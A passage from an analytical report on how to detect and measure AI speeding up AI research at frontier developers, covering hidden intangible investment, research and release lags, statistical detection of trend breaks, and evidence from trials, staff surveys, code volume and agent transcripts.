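Their software figures are weaker evidence than the large samples suggest. They did not observe each firm's software and mostly calculated it as the firm's total assets times the average software share in its industry. The multiplier may therefore partly reflect other features of software-heavy industries, such as greater market power.

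The method would work even worse on frontier AI developers. There are too few of them for a regression, and the method assumes that a company's market value reflects assets it already has. Much of an AI developer's value depends on what investors expect from its future models. If investors become convinced that AI will soon automate research, the share price could double before the company has changed how it works, and an economist using this method would record an enormous hidden investment. If the price then fell after a rival's release, the economist would record a loss of those assets.

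### AI in American factories

Direct evidence on companies that adopt AI is scarce. The most detailed comes from surveys of American manufacturers that researchers designed with the US Census Bureau. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* that only 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. These plants mostly used AI for prediction, such as machine vision for quality control and software for sales forecasts, because the survey came before modern chatbots and agents.

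In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), McElheran, Yang and colleagues combined the answers into an index of how heavily each plant used AI and compared it with the plant's output. Plants that used more AI produced more, but the difference disappeared when the researchers compared plants of similar size in the same industry. When they also accounted for management practices, other digital technology and capital, a one-standard-deviation increase in the index was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity.

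Well-run plants may adopt more AI, which would hide some of the productivity loss from adopting it. To correct for this, McElheran and colleagues used the plants' answers to a question about barriers to AI. Plants that did not report a lack of AI expertise used somewhat more AI. The method assumes that this expertise has no other connection to productivity, which is hard to believe completely, even with controls for workers' education and management. The estimated loss for plants that adopted more AI because of their expertise was about 44%, which is far too large to be typical, and McElheran and colleagues do not treat it as typical. The abstract of a Census Bureau working-paper version, *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (2025), describes the findings as "causal evidence", but the December draft says that definitive causal estimates were not the aim.

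Changes inside the plants make the loss more believable. Plants that used AI more heavily held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut jobs. At older plants, about half of the productivity loss was associated with dropping management routines that had worked well before, such as tracking production targets. McElheran and colleagues conclude that the disruption was real and "not just mismeasurement". Brynjolfsson also co-wrote this study, and his original model can accommodate the result because it counts output lost to disruption as part of the investment. The difference still matters to a manager, because hidden assets can make a healthy company look unproductive, while disruption means that it produces less for a time.

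The evidence for a later recovery is weaker. Among younger plants, those with one standard deviation more AI use had about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. Among firms of all ages, heavier users of AI added jobs while manufacturing as a whole lost them. But these comparisons include only plants and firms that survived, so they leave out any that AI ruined. The survey did not ask when each plant adopted AI, and the performance data end in 2022, so McElheran and colleagues can't say how long the dip lasted.

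### What an AI developer builds without recording it

A frontier developer that adopts agents probably makes at least four kinds of intangible investment. It rebuilds its code so that agents can navigate it, writes automated tests, creates training environments and reorganises its teams. The salaries and computing for this work count as research costs, but the results don't count as research output. In the previous section, the most usable measure seemed to be the pace of finding compute multipliers relative to researchers and experiment compute. All four investments normally make that measure understate productivity at first and overstate it later.

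Suppose 100 researchers find 100 small improvements a year. Agents then raise each researcher's output by 25%, but 20 of the researchers spend the year rebuilding code. The other 80 find 80 × 1.25 = 100 improvements, so measured productivity doesn't change. The next year everyone returns to research, and the rebuilt code raises each researcher's output by another 10%. If they have enough experiment compute, they find 100 × 1.25 × 1.1 = 137.5 improvements. Measured productivity rises by 37.5% in the second year, although the agents had already raised each researcher's output by 25% in the first.

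In the second year the company does find improvements faster, and its models should improve faster too, but the surge is misleading as a trend. If the company changes nothing else, it finds 137.5 improvements again in the third year and productivity growth returns to zero. Hidden investment therefore distorts the acceleration factor less than it distorts estimates of what caused a speed-up and whether it will continue. The factor would be low while staff were rebuilding code and would rise when they finished.

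The error probably lasts longer for some of the four investments than for others. Rebuilt code could lose its value quickly if later agents cope well with messy code, and the company would then get little of the later boost. Automated tests should last longer, because the next generation of agents can use the same tests, and each use saves people from checking code by hand.

Training environments are sets of automatically scored tasks on which a model practises during reinforcement learning. A new environment can improve the very next model, so the figures should understate productivity only briefly at first. The developer can then reuse the environment for later models without repeating the work of building it, so those models appear to have needed unusually little research effort. The benefit ends when models solve nearly all the tasks and learn little from more practice.

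Reorganising teams can also make the figures overstate productivity. Learning to delegate to agents takes time and lowers measured productivity at first. But a company might stop training junior researchers because agents now do the tasks they used to learn on. The senior staff who taught them would have more time for research, and measured productivity would rise at once. This rise would be misleading because the company would be running down a hidden asset, which makes the growth of I in the formula negative. A shortage of experienced people would follow years later. The older factories that abandoned good management routines show that firms can lose such assets while adopting AI, though the damage there appeared quickly.

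### Making the tools as well as using them

An AI developer should have several advantages over a factory. Its staff know the tools well and can use a model before its release. Most firms have to adapt their work to the model, but a developer can also change the model. Because the product is mostly code, there are no machines to move, and agents can do some of the rebuilding. Developers are also young. OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, while the average plant in the main factory survey was 29 years old. McElheran and colleagues found that older plants suffered most of the losses.

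However, expertise in AI may help less than expected. The estimated 44% loss applies to plants that used more AI because they had people who understood it. Even if the estimate is exaggerated, it suggests that people can understand a technology without knowing how to organise a company around it.

A developer's tools also change every few months. A factory could install electric motors once and use the same layout for decades, but a research team that has learned to supervise one agent closely may soon need to manage twenty that work overnight. Even short adjustments could overlap. Under the formula, the understatement can continue for as long as intangible investment grows much faster than output. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that this happened with American software for over two decades. A developer that makes its own tools should recover faster from any single change, but it won't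 necessarily have accurate figures sooner.

### Can the J-curve excuse any missing gain?

The obvious objection is that hidden investment is too convenient an explanation. Because s and the growth of I are unknown, someone can always choose values that turn a disappointing figure into a good one, and so claim that AI is working whether or not measured productivity rises.

The 2018 paper calculates how much hidden AI investment would explain a slowdown in US output growth. Growth had slowed by about half a percentage point a year, which was worth about $107 billion in 2017. Recorded corporate investment in AI was between $26 billion and $39 billion in 2016, so hidden investment could explain the whole shortfall if it was 2.7 to 4.1 times the recorded amount. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call this "not implausible", and add that AI investment was too small to explain much of the gap in earlier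 years. But they calculated the hidden investment from the shortfall it was meant to explain, so the result shows only that the explanation is possible.

Bounfour and colleagues' study has a related weakness. Some of their multipliers were below one, including those for software in France and Japan. Taken literally, this means that investors valued the software at less than it cost. The researchers treated these results as anomalies and replaced them with the average for all five countries. Discarding unfavourable estimates makes their method a poor test of the theory behind it. However, they report that their conclusions don't change if they assume no hidden investment in those cases, and the large US estimates did not need replacing.

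The theory can be tested once researchers estimate the investment separately. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues corrected for hidden investment in intangibles, the productivity slowdown after 2004 became larger. Official annual productivity growth fell by 1.23 percentage points, while corrected growth fell by 1.68 points, because hidden investment had added more to growth before the slowdown than after it. They reported that hidden investment could not explain the slowdown, at least if each dollar of recorded investment always came with the same amount of hidden investment.

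An AI developer's investment in work such as rebuilding code and writing tests can hide only a limited productivity gain. If agents double what each researcher gets done, measured output stays flat only if half of all research effort goes into such work. Hiding a fourfold increase would take three quarters of the effort, and an eightfold increase would take seven eighths. Disruption to the remaining work could hide somewhat more, but a company would surely notice if most of its researchers had stopped doing research. Investment could plausibly hide a gain of 20% or 50% for a year or two, but it can't hide productivity that keeps doubling.

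A developer could also test this explanation by comparing its own teams, because they don't all change their methods at the same time. It could log the hours and compute each team spends on rebuilding, then compare teams that finished a year ago with similar teams that haven't started. Both groups face the same shortage of easy ideas, so that shortage can't explain a difference between them. The comparison should count research results rather than finished models, which take longer to appear. The claim that hidden investment is masking a gain would be refuted if the teams that finished now spend little time on rebuilding and use agents heavily, but still produce no more results per researcher and per unit of experiment compute than the others. This holds even if newer models made the rebuilt code obsolete before it produced any benefit, because the investment would then have failed to produce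 a gain.

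## How long would it take for a speed-up to become visible?

A developer that compares its own teams could find a gain in research productivity fairly soon, because it would be counting research results. Anyone who judges by the models has to wait longer, because the better research must first be used in a finished model, and then enough models must appear to show that the faster pace isn't chance.

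### What economists know about research lags

Pakes and Schankerman (1984), in *The Rate of Obsolescence of Patents, Research Gestation Lags*, divided the first delay into two parts. The gestation lag runs from when the average research dollar is spent to the end of the project, and the application lag runs from there to the first revenue. They used an earlier study of industrial projects to calculate a total of 1.17 years for electronics (0.82 gestation + 0.35 application) and 2.40 years for machinery (2.09 + 0.31). A survey of about 36 firms found longer application lags, of one to one and a half years, partly because it covered defence and space work. Their final estimate for the two lags together was 1.2 to 2.5 years.

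Other methods give longer lags. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), in *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, cite a survey in which 45% of companies reported one to two years between the start of development and a new product, while 40% reported two to five. Statistical studies of R&D's effect on profits or productivity have put the average lag at four to six years, and one found a lag of 20 years. But Griliches and Mairesse found some evidence in 1984 that the effect drops sharply after two years.

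These studies don't all measure the same interval, and the interval is also hard to estimate because most firms change their research spending slowly. If a firm's spending grows 5% every year, its spending from two years earlier and its spending from five years earlier also grow 5% every year, so a regression can't separate their effects on this year's output. Hall and colleagues conclude that economists lack the natural experiments they would need to separate these effects. Pakes and Schankerman avoided the problem by using records of individual projects, and the same approach suits an AI developer.

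### From an idea to a released model

No frontier developer publishes the length of each stage, so these estimates are rough. The longest stage is probably pretraining, the first part of training, in which the model learns to predict text. In *gw's Shortform*, the forum user gw (2026) cites outside estimates of three to four months for the largest runs. Reinforcement learning and safety tests follow. METR (2026) had access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 for ten business days before its release, which suggests that the tests take at least two weeks. If small-scale trials and reinforcement learning take a month each, an improvement to pretraining reaches the public after about six months.

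An improvement to reinforcement learning can arrive sooner, because the developer can apply it to a model that has already finished pretraining. On the same assumptions, it would take about two and a half months. Another forum user, dprkay (2026), guesses in *dprkay's Shortform* that pretraining improvements take three to six months and improvements to later stages take less. dprkay adds that researchers also need time to learn to use a new model well.

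A sudden speed-up in research becomes visible gradually because some improvements take longer to show up than others. If half of a developer's improvements take two and a half months to show up and half take six, a doubling of research speed would look like a 1.5-fold increase after two and a half months and a full doubling after six.

### Which date belongs to a model?

An analyst who plots capability over time can date a model by the end of its training, its first wide use inside the company or its public release. The end of training is closest to the research that produced the model. Wide internal use is better for studying feedback, because the model can then start to help develop its successors. Outsiders usually know only the release date, which Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) used for OpenAI's models in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Some measures allow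 an even earlier date. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

A constant delay between training and release shifts the trend line to the right without changing its slope, but a changing delay distorts the slope. For example, two models might finish training a year apart. If the developer waits six months to release the first and two months to release the second, they come out eight months apart, and a year of progress looks 1.5 times as fast as it was. If the waits are reversed, the releases are 16 months apart, and a real doubling of the pace looks like a 1.5-fold speed-up.

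Dating models inconsistently causes a similar error. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's assessment of Anthropic used data on both released and unreleased models. If an analyst dates older models by release but the newest by internal use two months before release, progress that took six months can appear to have taken four.

The lead of internal models over public ones is hard to measure. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* summarises METR's estimates for early 2026. The best public models succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about 12 hours, and the companies' internal models probably did so on tasks of 16 hours or more. If that task length doubles every four months, the internal models were at least seven weeks ahead. But METR's range for the public models alone was 5 to 61 hours.

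### When a faster pace stands out from the noise

Random error causes the second delay. Anthropic fitted a line to eight models' scores on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI) and found a rise of 13.6 points a year up to Claude Opus 4.6. Suppose each score has a standard error of two points, so about two thirds of scores fall within two points of the true value. Analysts often treat a gap of two standard errors, here four points, as too large to plausibly be due to chance.

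If the pace doubles, the gap between new models and the old line grows by another 13.6 points a year, or 1.13 points a month. It reaches four points after 4 / 1.13 ≈ 3.5 months. For an acceleration factor f, the general formula is:

months = 12 × 4 / (13.6 × (f − 1))

| Acceleration factor | Months until the gap reaches four points |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 35 |
| 1.3 | 12 |
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 2 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 1.2 |

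A factor of 1.1, which a researcher uplift of 1.5 produced in the example at the start, would stay hidden for almost three years.

Even these times are optimistic. After 3.5 months the expected gap is exactly four points, so there is only a 50% chance of detecting it. The old line is also uncertain, since Anthropic fitted it to only eight models. If those models were evenly spread over two years, the wait grows to about seven months once we allow for that uncertainty and require an 84% chance of detection.

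A gradual speed-up takes even longer to detect. If the pace rises steadily at a rate that would double it in a year, the gap takes about nine months to reach four points. By then, progress is already almost 1.8 times as fast as before.

The standard error also doesn't account for the choice of benchmarks. Anthropic placed its Claude Mythos Preview model 5.8 points above the old line. But Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put the same model on the trend line for Epoch AI's public index.

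### A jump or a lasting change

One high score can come from a lucky discovery or an unusually large training run. To show that the pace has changed, an analyst has to estimate a new slope from the models released after the change. With releases every two months, two models give a slope with a standard error of 17 points a year, which is more than the 13.6 extra points a year that a doubling would add. Three models reduce the standard error to 8.5 and four reduce it to 5.4, which is small enough to detect a doubling. Those four models span six months. Three models spread over the same six months would give a standard error of 5.7, so more frequent releases shorten the wait only a little.

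The doubt lasted for months after Mythos Preview came out. The blog post *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested that the jump could be temporary if the model had used more training compute than the trend implied. Anthropic's later Opus 4.7 was only one point above the old trend line, though it may have been a smaller model. Seven months after Mythos Preview's release, dprkay could still fit Anthropic's scores with a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. dprkay read METR's assessment as ruling out a jump alone, but a jump combined with a faster pace remained possible. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that combination earlier, when models trained to reason at length before answering arrived.

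Even a full year of data leaves a wide range of plausible speed-ups. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's 95% confidence interval for the acceleration at Anthropic since October 2025 was 1.5 to 2.8.

### Break dates chosen after seeing the data

The 3.5-month calculation assumes that the analyst knows when the pace changed. In practice, people choose the date after looking at the scores, and their choice can greatly change the estimated speed-up. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports two of Anthropic's estimates. With the break at Opus 4.5, growth rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. With the break at Opus 4.6, one model later, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4, a factor of 4.28. Only two months separate Opus 4.6 from Mythos Preview, so the second estimate depends almost entirely on one high score.

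Repeated checking also raises the chance of a false alarm. A single model has a 2.3% chance of scoring more than two standard errors above an unchanged trend. If an analyst checks all 12 models a developer releases in a year, the chance of at least one false alarm is 24%. To bring the yearly risk back to 2.3%, the analyst must require a gap of 2.9 standard errors, or 5.8 points, and a doubled pace then takes just over five months to show. With a standard error of two points, Mythos Preview would only just have passed this test.

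Epoch AI used a stricter method. It fitted eight kinds of curve to early data, including straight lines, lines with a break and exponential curves, and compared their predictions with later scores, mainly from the following six months. A break that only fits noise should predict those scores badly. However, the analyst has to wait for the later scores, and the method can miss a real change when there are few models. One of Epoch AI's four measures showed no acceleration, but that measure had only about a year of data from before the reasoning models.

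A change in release schedule can also create an apparent break. When a developer releases a model every six months, its best public model is on average three months old. If it switches to a release every two months, the average age falls to one month, which adds a one-time gain of two months of public progress even if the pace of research hasn't changed. Epoch AI checked for this by drawing straight lines between record-setting models instead of holding the best score flat until the next release.

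The date chosen for the start of a speed-up also affects how people explain it. The forum user nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), observes that OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was scaling up the same kind of reinforcement learning as OpenAI, a year later. Someone who looks only at the later date will naturally credit coding agents instead, because they had become useful by then.

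### Stored-up research

Delays can also make a speed-up appear where none occurred. Suppose a developer's research yields 13.6 index points a year, half from pretraining and half from later stages. For two years its new pretraining runs fail, so its models improve by only 6.8 points a year while 13.6 points of pretraining gains accumulate unused. Then a run succeeds, and one model gains all 13.6 points at once. In the six months around its release, the index rises 17 points, five times the previous pace.

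Waiting for more models doesn't fully solve this problem. Once pretraining works again, the developer returns to 13.6 points a year, which looks like a lasting doubling from 6.8 even though its researchers have worked at the same pace throughout. An analyst can avoid this mistake by using one baseline that covers both the years of failed runs and the catch-up, but only if they know something about what happened inside the company. The example is plausible, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model known as Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research paying off at the same time, according to gw.

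### How far progress moves during the wait

The table adds the two delays, assuming six months from research to release, a new public model every two months and the two-point standard error. Because releases are two months apart, an analyst waits an extra month on average for the next one.

| | Twice the old pace | Four times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| First model clearly above the old line | 10.5 months | 8.2 months |
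| Progress by then, in months at the old pace | 21 | 33 |
| A lasting change distinguishable from a jump | 13 months | 9 months |
| Progress by then, in months at the old pace | 26 | 36 |

A larger speed-up is easier to see, but more progress happens before anyone sees it, because the six months in the pipeline don't get shorter. Suppose the whole gain came from reinforcement learning. If the pace doubled, the first warning would arrive after 7 months, when developers had made as much progress as they would have in 14 months at the old pace. If the pace quadrupled, it would arrive after 4.7 months, with 19 months' worth of progress made. The table also assumes that the new pace is constant. Cotra expects acceleration to increase as models improve, in which case more of the progress would happen in the later months of the wait.

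Access to a company's private data removes part of the delay. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version. On 5 November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July to be low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed its early warning threshold. The public learned this 16 weeks after 15 July. At twice the old pace, 16 weeks of research produces what used to take more than seven months, and at four times the old pace, it produces what used to take about fifteen.

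## Do staff reports and experiments show how much AI helps researchers?

A speed-up can take many months to show in released models, but uplift rises as soon as researchers get more done in a week, so measuring it accurately could give a much earlier warning. Uplift is hard to measure because it compares the work people do with AI to the work they would have done without it, and nobody can observe both. Researchers have tried to get around this by allowing AI on randomly chosen tasks, asking staff to guess, comparing today's output with output from before AI, and estimating how long the work in agents' logs would have taken by hand. For work done since late 2025, these methods have given uplift figures from about 1 to 13.

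### A trial in which AI slowed people down

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen software developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, in large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

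The developers had to define each task before the coin flip. Earlier field experiments counted lines of code or finished changes, which can both rise without any real gain if AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%, an uplift of 1.25. Their measured uplift on these tasks was about 0.84. Outside experts were even further off, with economists predicting a 39% cut and machine learning experts a 38% cut.

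Becker and colleagues warn against applying the slowdown to other settings. The projects averaged over a million lines of code and had strict standards, and their developers already knew them well, which left less for AI to add. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, so some of the lost time may have gone into learning it. Those with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work faster with AI. But in a talk on the trial, *Long Tasks and Experienced Open Source Dev Productivity*, Becker (2025) explained that this result depends on how the analysis classifies one developer, who had logged 140 hours in Cursor but conservatively reported 50. Becker accepts that learning may explain part of the slowdown, but doubts that it explains the whole gap between the believed and measured effects of AI.

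The slowdown result is out of date because agents have replaced the tools these developers used. Their misjudgment of AI's effect on their speed still matters, since most later estimates of uplift rely on people's beliefs.

### Why METR gave up on the method

METR (2026) began a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025. It collected more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. The returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The newly recruited developers took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, and METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much AI's effect has grown.

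The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of those METR surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, and another completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do slow work.

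Suppose a developer has ten tasks. Six take two hours each with or without AI, and the other four take four hours each without AI but one hour with it. All ten take 28 hours without AI and 16 hours with it, an uplift of 1.75. If she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, it will show no effect.

Agents also made the timing unreliable. A developer who gives one task to an agent often works on another while waiting, and then can't easily say how long the first task took. A trial that compares single tasks also misses much of the benefit of running several agents at once.

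METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the raw results show, because the missing people and tasks were the ones most likely to benefit from AI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the method "now unreliable". METR has considered assigning each person, rather than each task, to work with or without AI. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but even more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would need more people to detect the same effect. Higher pay and shorter experiments might help for a while, but persuading people to work without AI will cost more as it becomes more useful.

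### Asking people how much AI helps

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents imagine working without AI rather than giving it up. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026 and asked about speed and value separately. For speed, METR asked how much longer their tasks would have taken without AI. For value, it asked, among other questions, how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as the previous month's.

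The median answer was 3 for speed but 1.4 to 2 for value, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap like this. With AI, a researcher might spend an hour building an interactive dashboard that would have taken two days by hand, but the dashboard may add little to the project. Uplift is meant to describe research output, which the value questions measure more closely.

Even the value answers may be too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave lower figures than any other group. METR examined the seven respondents who claimed a gain of at least tenfold on two or more value questions. It could see public work from only two, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR contacted by email responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

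Anthropic has surveyed its own staff about how much a model helps them and whether it could replace an entry-level researcher. In the early 2026 survey on Claude Opus 4.6, 16 people estimated their uplift at between 1.3 and 8, with a median of 2. Anthropic relied mainly on this survey when it argued in its February 2026 risk report that the model could not automate research.

The most detailed criticism of that argument is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Anthropic had asked 16 people whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer they could choose was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 had thought the chance was 40%, they would have appeared to rule it out unanimously.

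The wording could also have influenced the answers. At the top of the survey, Anthropic told staff that the survey was a main input for ruling the danger level in or out, and it labelled the key table as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic asked the five people who initially gave a higher answer than "Unlikely" to clarify what they meant, but it did not follow up with people whose answers implied less risk. One of the five never answered the question directly, and METR found that Anthropic had counted the missing response as negative.

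METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it based this on other evidence, including its own tests and months of public use without any credible report of automated research. It also objected that the survey question was too narrow, because research could speed up enormously even if the model couldn't fully replace anyone. For example, AI might run all the experiments while people still chose the direction.

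In April 2026, Anthropic published a similar survey of 18 staff in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't follow up this time.

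The same system card gave an average uplift of about 4 "relative to zero AI assistance", from a separate and larger poll. According to Anthropic's later *When AI builds itself*, 130 staff from its research teams answered the poll in March 2026, and the median respondent reported about four times as much output as without any AI, on the kinds of projects they would have been working on anyway. Comparing with no AI is better than comparing with the past, as Anthropic's earlier *Claude at Work Survey* did with answers such as "I get less done than before", because people's projects and skills also change over time. Even so, Anthropic expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4.

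### What a true fourfold gain would mean

*If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a post by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, takes the uplift figure of 4 in its strictest sense, to mean that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every employee, without AI, could do four hours of work in one. Meetings, reading and deciding what to try would all have to go four times as fast, or other work would have to speed up enough to compensate.

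The researcher at the start of this report spent 16 hours a week coding and 24 on everything else. To reach an uplift of 4, she would have to finish the same week's work in 10 hours. Even if her coding took no time, she would still have to do the other 24 hours of work in 10 hours.

Redwood Research considers this very unlikely. Its low-confidence guess is about 1.55, and it thinks well-informed Anthropic employees would give a figure closer to 1.5 than 4. If a 4 were confirmed, the post's author would shorten the median forecast for AI that fully automates coding from four years away to about 1.3 years.

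The disagreement may be partly about definitions. "Four times as productive" could also mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, or that the company would need four times as many people without it. Both are weaker claims, because last week's tasks may include some that people took on only because AI made them quick, and four people working in parallel get less done than one person working four times as fast. Anthropic's published wording doesn't make clear which meaning its staff had in mind. Redwood Research therefore suggests surveying people who understand the different definitions, even if they are not a representative sample of the company.

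### Eight times as much code

Developers can also measure output without asking their staff. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reports that its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day to the company's codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added. Anthropic says the eightfold figure "almost certainly" overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity rather than quality.

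Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure nevertheless implies an uplift above 2. The argument uses a production function like the ones economists use for firms, but with code and all other research work as the inputs. Let β be the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and M the growth in code. If AI helps with nothing except code, and the time people spend on each kind of work stays the same, uplift is:

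U = M^β

Kwa sets β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that the people consulted for the analysis found reasonable. Uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

This formula assumes that extra code can partly make up for a lack of other work, but code may be of little use without more ideas and analysis. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. Kwa repeated the calculation with different elasticities, assuming that researchers divide their hours in the most productive way.

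| Elasticity of substitution | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes with how well code substitutes for other work, because the speed-up in coding must also change to match the eightfold growth in code. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will move their time away from coding, so they can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees many hours for other work. If code is a good substitute, they will spend almost all their time coding, and a smaller speed-up per hour is enough.

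Kwa's argument also shows that the 40-hour example ignores how AI can change the mix of work a researcher does. If coding took half her time without AI and her mix of work stayed the same, infinitely fast coding would give her only a 2x uplift, and her code output could also only double. Since Anthropic's engineers produced eight times as much code, they must have changed their mix of work, or much of the extra code must be worth little.

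The result depends more on β than on the elasticity. If coding took 40% of the original time, as in the 40-hour example, the formula gives 2.3. It gives 2 if coding took a third of the time, and less than 2 if coding took a smaller share. Anthropic's count covers everyone who contributes code, but the formula requires the growth in code written by researchers alone.

Kwa considers several reasons the extra code could be worth less than the old code. AI may write more lines to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as much code per task with it, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. Dividing by 1.83 reduces the eightfold growth to about 4.4-fold. If AI also speeds up important code less than routine code, Kwa's estimate falls to between 1.84 and 2.08.

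But longer code probably can't explain most of the growth. Output per person was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and rose to 5.8 times and then 8 times the old level in the next two quarters. Kwa's impression is that the newer models don't write much longer code than their predecessors.

People may be writing code they barely need, which is harder to rule out. For example, Kwa's colleagues have used agents to chart how all the tasks in a project depend on each other, and to redo a project's entire statistical analysis for a single check. People may also code more because it has become fun, even when other work would help the research more. Kwa still thinks an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents is reasonable, though others at METR disagree.

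Extra code creates work for people other than its author. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes data from 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. Individual output rose, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per code change all grew several times faster. Anthropic has also found that human review has become a bottleneck, although many of its staff think that Claude's code is now about as good as human code. If one engineer writes twice as much code and a colleague loses half a day checking it, a count of code includes the extra output but not the lost time.

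A developer could instead measure what share of its code changes still need a person to steer or contribute. But even if that share were 90%, AI could be helping its researchers a lot or only a little, because a change that needs one sentence of guidance would count the same as one that needs a day of human work.

### Time saved in agents' logs

Coding agents keep transcripts of their sessions, which show what the person asked for and what the agent produced. METR (2026) used 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own technical staff, all from January 2026, to estimate how much time Claude Code had saved them.

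To measure the time people spent, METR divided each day into ten-minute windows and counted every window in which the person typed at least one message. A window counted only once, even if the person was directing several agents in it. One language model then summarised the long transcripts, and a second estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the same successful results by hand. METR told the second model to leave out failed and abandoned work, as well as work that existed only because of the agents, such as setting them up.

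The ratio of the two times ranged from about 1.5 to 13 across the seven people. The person with the highest ratio usually ran more than two main agents at once, while the other six averaged between 1.05 and 1.52 agents. Running several agents at once probably saves time, but people may also give the extra agents less important work.

METR treats these ratios as soft upper bounds on uplift. When it checked the model's time estimates against 34 human ones, the two were typically within a factor of two or three of each other, but the model's were usually longer. Staff also tend to work on things they know well, so they would have been faster without AI than a generic engineer. The method doesn't count long stretches when a person reads an agent's work without typing, which would make the savings look larger than they were.

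The transcripts also leave out most work that people do without agents. If a researcher spends four hours directing agents at a ratio of 4 and another four in meetings, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI instead of 8, an uplift of 2.5. The ratio is not a strict upper bound on uplift, because AI might help even more with some work outside Claude Code, such as writing or analysis, though METR doubts that this was true for its own staff.

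An AI developer could repeat this study cheaply across thousands of employees. The absolute numbers would still be unreliable, but changes over time might be informative if the company used the same model for every estimate and tracked which kinds of tasks people chose.

### People move to the work AI does well

Tracking the tasks matters because AI changes what people choose to do. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes to Anthropic's software that sharply reduced one type of error. The engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. Counting this as four years saved would be misleading, because without Claude nobody at Anthropic would have spent four years on it.

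Suppose AI makes a researcher 1.25 times as fast at her core work and 10 times as fast at building extra tools and charts, so she builds far more tools.

| | Speed-up from AI | Hours a week before AI | Hours a week now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core research | 1.25 | 38 | 30 |
| Extra tools and charts | 10 | 2 | 10 |

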